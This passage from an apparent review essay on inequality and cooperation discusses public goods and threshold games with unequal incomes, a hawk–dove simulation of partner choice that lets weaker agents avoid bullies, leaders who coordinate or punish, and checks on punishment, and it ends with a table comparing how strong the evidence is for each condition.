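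| | Incomes | Productivities | Each player's payoff if both give everything | Richer player's payoff if nobody gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 24 and 24 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 38.4 | 24 |
| Only incomes differ | 36 and 12 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 38.4 | 36 |
| Richer player is more productive | 36 and 12 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 42 | 36 |
| Richer player is less productive | 36 and 12 | 1.3 and 1.9 | 34.8 | 36 |

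Full cooperation yields the most when the more productive player has more to contribute. If the richer player is less productive, she ends up with less under full cooperation than if nobody contributed, so even the promise of continued cooperation gives her no reason to contribute all her income.

The participants behaved broadly as these incentives suggest. They gave about 70% of their income both when they were equal and when the richer player was more productive, but about 55% when the richer player was less productive. Both players gave everything in 43.5% of rounds when the richer player was more productive, and in 18.3% when the richer player was less productive.

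As in the earlier experiment, pairs had the largest joint payoff when the richer member was also the more productive one. They earned more because more of the money came from the member whose contributions produced more, not because they contributed a larger share of their income than equal pairs did. The same arrangement gave the highest joint payoff in groups of four. Because players shared the proceeds equally, the final payoffs within unequal pairs were closer together than the members' incomes had been.

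The second kind is a threshold game, as when neighbours need a certain sum before a builder will start work. Suppose the incomes are again 36 and 12, both players are equally productive, and each gets a reward of 20 if together they contribute at least 24.

| Richer player gives | Poorer player gives | Richer player's payoff | Poorer player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36 | 12 |
| 18 | 6 | 38 | 26 |
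| 12 | 12 | 44 | 20 |
| 12 | 6 | 24 | 6 |

It is an equilibrium for the richer player to give 18 and the poorer player 6, and also for each to give 12. The poorer player prefers the first, in which both give half their income, and the richer player prefers the second. If each gives the amount from the equilibrium they prefer, they contribute 18 in total and get nothing for it, which leaves both worse off than if they had given nothing. Players with equal incomes don't have this problem, because 12 each is both an equal amount and an equal share of income.

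Groups with unequal incomes reached the threshold less often than groups of equals and had lower joint payoffs, whether or not the richer members were also more productive. Pairs missed the threshold most often in the early rounds and then improved, but unequal groups of four did badly throughout. Differences in productivity alone did little harm to pairs.

Reciprocity may explain why the two games differ. In the linear game, players tended to give more after their partner had given more. In the threshold game, they responded little to their partner's last contribution or gave less after a large one, which makes sense because the more a partner gives, the less they need to add to reach the threshold.

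In an earlier threshold experiment by Wang and colleagues, with 558 participants, pairs reached the threshold about 90% of the time when their incomes were equal and less often when they were unequal. Most participants said afterwards that it was fairest for both players to give the same proportion of their income, but only about a quarter of the unequal pairs consistently did this. When unequal pairs missed the threshold, usually either the richer player or both players had given less than half.

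The richer player didn't control the poorer one in any of these games, because anyone could keep their income without penalty. But wealth can make one person depend less on an agreement. In the example, if the players are giving 18 and 6 and the project collapses, the richer player loses 2 and the poorer player loses 14. By Emerson's reasoning, the richer player can therefore press for better terms. If each gives 12, both gain 8 compared with having no project, but the poorer player has to give everything he has.

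Wealth becomes control when the richer party can also decide whether the poorer one gets something essential. This could happen without any change in income, for instance if the richer of two neighbours bought the only road to the other's house. We can't learn much about this kind of control from experiments in which people differ only in income.

### Choosing whom to deal with

In most of the experiments so far, people have had to stay with the partner or group they were given. In Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the bullies*, simulated agents can learn to stay away from those who treat them badly. The model uses a hawk–dove game, the biologists' version of chicken, with 20 agents ranked by fighting ability. In every round each agent visits one other agent, and they contest a resource:

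| | Other plays dove | Other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 1 |
| Agent plays hawk | 1, 0.4 | *f* to the higher-ranked, 0 to the lower-ranked |

The number *f* measures how much power matters. If *f* is 0, a fight is worthless to both sides, so rank makes no difference. If *f* is 1, the higher-ranked agent gets as much from a fight as it would if the other gave way.

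Agents know whether they are visiting or being visited, and this lets them avoid fights. Under a host-guest convention, visitors play hawk and hosts play dove. Under an ownership convention, they do the reverse. In both cases, an agent that yields in one role takes more in the other. Foley and colleagues count following such a convention as cooperation, though avoiding fights is different from contributing to a common project at one's own expense.

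Now suppose that everybody follows the host-guest convention, agents meet at random, and *f* is 0.6. An agent makes one visit a round and receives one on average, so it earns 1 as a guest and 0.4 as a host, or 1.4 in total. If the highest-ranked agent fights its visitors instead of giving way, it earns 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. Bullying earns it more whenever *f* is above 0.4, the payoff for giving way.

If agents can choose whom to visit, the bully's visitors soon learn to go elsewhere, since they get 0 from the bully and 1 from an agent that yields. The bully then earns only the 1 from its own visits, less than the 1.4 it could have earned by following the convention.

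The simulations confirm that choice matters. The agents learned by trial and error over a million rounds, and Foley and colleagues averaged the results over 200 runs. When agents met at random, the highest-ranked ones began to bully once *f* reached 0.4. At about 0.7 the convention collapsed, and the top half of the population always played hawk while the bottom half always played dove.

When agents chose their partners, bullies appeared at the same point, but the rest of the population kept to the host-guest convention however large *f* became. The share of bullies peaked at about 20%, when *f* was 0.7. It fell to about 15% at 0.9, apparently because most of the visitors that high-ranking agents still received were aggressive, so those agents did better to yield at home.

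Partner choice also changed who earned the most. High-ranking agents did best when meetings were random, but low-ranking agents did best when agents could choose, because they attracted visitors and earned 0.4 from each. An agent with five visitors earns 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3 in a round, three times as much as a bully that nobody visits. According to the abstract, no competitive hierarchy forms when agents can choose partners, but the results describe one, in which agents visit those they outrank.

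In the last version of the model, an agent's rank rises and falls with its accumulated earnings. Popular agents earn a lot and rise, then learn that they can win fights and start to bully. Their visitors leave, so the bullies earn less and lose rank, then learn to cooperate again. All agents spend a similar amount of time at each rank, so their long-run earnings are equal even though some agent is always on top.

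These changes lead to some unpleasant visits, because agents don't know one another's ranks beforehand and discover that a former cooperator has become a bully only by visiting it. Fights made up about 11% of interactions in this version, compared with 31% when agents met at random.

The model explains well why the ability to leave can protect weaker agents. A bully loses income when others stop visiting it, and if rank depends on earnings, it loses power too. Each weaker agent can move somewhere better on its own, so they don't have to coordinate to punish the bully.

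But much of this protection comes from favourable assumptions. Hosts can't refuse visitors, so an agent can avoid a bully's home but can't keep the bully out of its own. In the model, a host still gains 0.4 from a bully's visit, so it benefits from having more visitors even when they are bullies. If the host lost 0.4 from each such visit instead, the agent with five visitors would lose 1 a round overall. Bullies in the model also can't punish agents that leave or stop them from going elsewhere.

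The convention survived even when agents learned whom to visit far more slowly than they learned how to behave. If they change partners very slowly, though, the cycles become so long that the same agents may stay on top throughout a simulation. Foley and colleagues suggest this may be why the rich often get richer in societies where people are free, in principle, to change their connections.

The effect of partner choice also depends on who has it. In the extortion experiments, only the stronger player could replace a partner, and many used that power to take more. Even free choice doesn't help everyone who is poor or unproductive. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang point out that more productive people prefer to work with each other, so free choice of partners may widen an existing gap. Being able to leave a bully protects people only if someone else wants to work with them.

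### Leaders who coordinate or enforce

A leader may help a group that can't agree on a plan. In the threshold game, suppose someone both players listen to proposes that they give 15 and 9. The richer player then ends up with 41 and the poorer with 23, each more than they would get without the project. Once each expects the other to follow the proposal, neither can gain by departing from it, so the leader doesn't need the power to punish.

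The proposer can still affect the division. Any split that adds up to exactly 24 gives the same joint payoff of 64, so a richer leader might propose 12 each and a poorer one might propose 19 and 5. Both proposals solve the coordination problem, but each favours the leader who makes it.

*The ecology of wealth inequality in animal societies* describes a rough pattern in research on collective action that fits this example. Unequal resources typically reduce cooperation, while unequal social influence can increase it by solving coordination problems and eliminating free-riding. However, influence over a group need not include the power to harm its members.

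Enforcing cooperation requires the power to punish. Everyone in a group benefits when somebody punishes a member who contributes nothing, but each would rather someone else did it. Giving one member much greater power to punish might solve this, because that member can act alone and everyone knows whose job it is. In some experiments, groups have tacitly left the punishing to their strongest member, even when that member lost money by punishing, and have maintained cooperation more efficiently than groups of equals. This advantage isn't guaranteed, since the unequal groups that Nikiforakis and colleagues studied did no better than groups of equals.

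Nikiforakis and colleagues also give the main reason for caution, which is that a group relying on one strong member depends on what that member wants. This makes it more vulnerable to one badly behaved member than a group of four equals would be. If the strong member contributes nothing, the others may be unable to discipline them, and those who contribute only as long as everyone does will probably stop too.

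Research on punishment suggests that checks on those who punish can help sustain cooperation. Casari and Luini (2009), in *Cooperation under Alternative Punishment Institutions*, found more cooperation in a public goods game when punishment needed the consent of others than when individuals could punish on their own. Bone and colleagues cite work suggesting that a central authority's punishments promote cooperation better when the group elected the authority than when the experimenters picked it at random. Requiring consent may prevent spiteful or mistaken punishments, and electing the authority may make people more willing to accept its punishments.

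Casari and Luini's result is about limiting punishment by any individual, not specifically by a leader. The difference between bosses and kings is more direct evidence about leaders. However, a cap on what a leader can take protects the others only if the leader can't remove it.

Cooperation also depends on what followers know about their leader. In an experiment that Bone and colleagues describe, a senior worker could suggest how much a junior partner should invest and punish them for disobeying. Junior workers refused when they knew the senior was exploiting them, but were more likely to obey when they didn't know exactly how much the senior earned.

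Secrecy made the junior workers more cooperative, but refusing to cooperate was one of their few checks on the senior. A leader who raises cooperation by hiding the accounts therefore also makes the group easier to exploit.

### The conditions compared

The table compares how each condition affects cooperation and the way the agents divide what they earn. The ratings in the last column apply to people or agents in the situations tested, and they would all be lower for workplaces or governments.

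| Condition | Effect on cooperation | Effect on division | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two players can punish more severely, but both can sit out | About halfway between two weak players and two strong ones | Unclear, because the experiments focused on behaviour | Moderate: two experiments with 120 people each and low stakes |
| One member of a group can punish more severely | None detected when average power is the same | The stronger member earns more | Moderate: one experiment with several versions, in which nobody could identify a punisher |
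| The richer player is also more productive, and returns are linear | Contributions similar to those of equals in pairs, with a higher joint payoff | More equal than the players' original incomes | Strong: similar results in separate experiments and in groups of two and four |
| Incomes differ, and the reward depends on reaching a threshold | Groups reach the threshold less often and earn less together | Less equal than in groups with equal incomes | Strong: large experiments with groups of two and four |
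| Agents can choose whom to visit | Most avoid fights, even when the power gap is large | Low-ranking agents earn more, or earnings even out if rank depends on them | Weak: simulations only, with hosts who can't refuse visitors |
| A leader proposes a plan | Can prevent failures of coordination | Can favour the leader | Moderate for the first effect; the second follows from the example |
| Punishment needs the consent of others | Higher than when individuals punish alone | Unclear | Moderate, but weak for leaders, because it comes from a test of punishment within a group |
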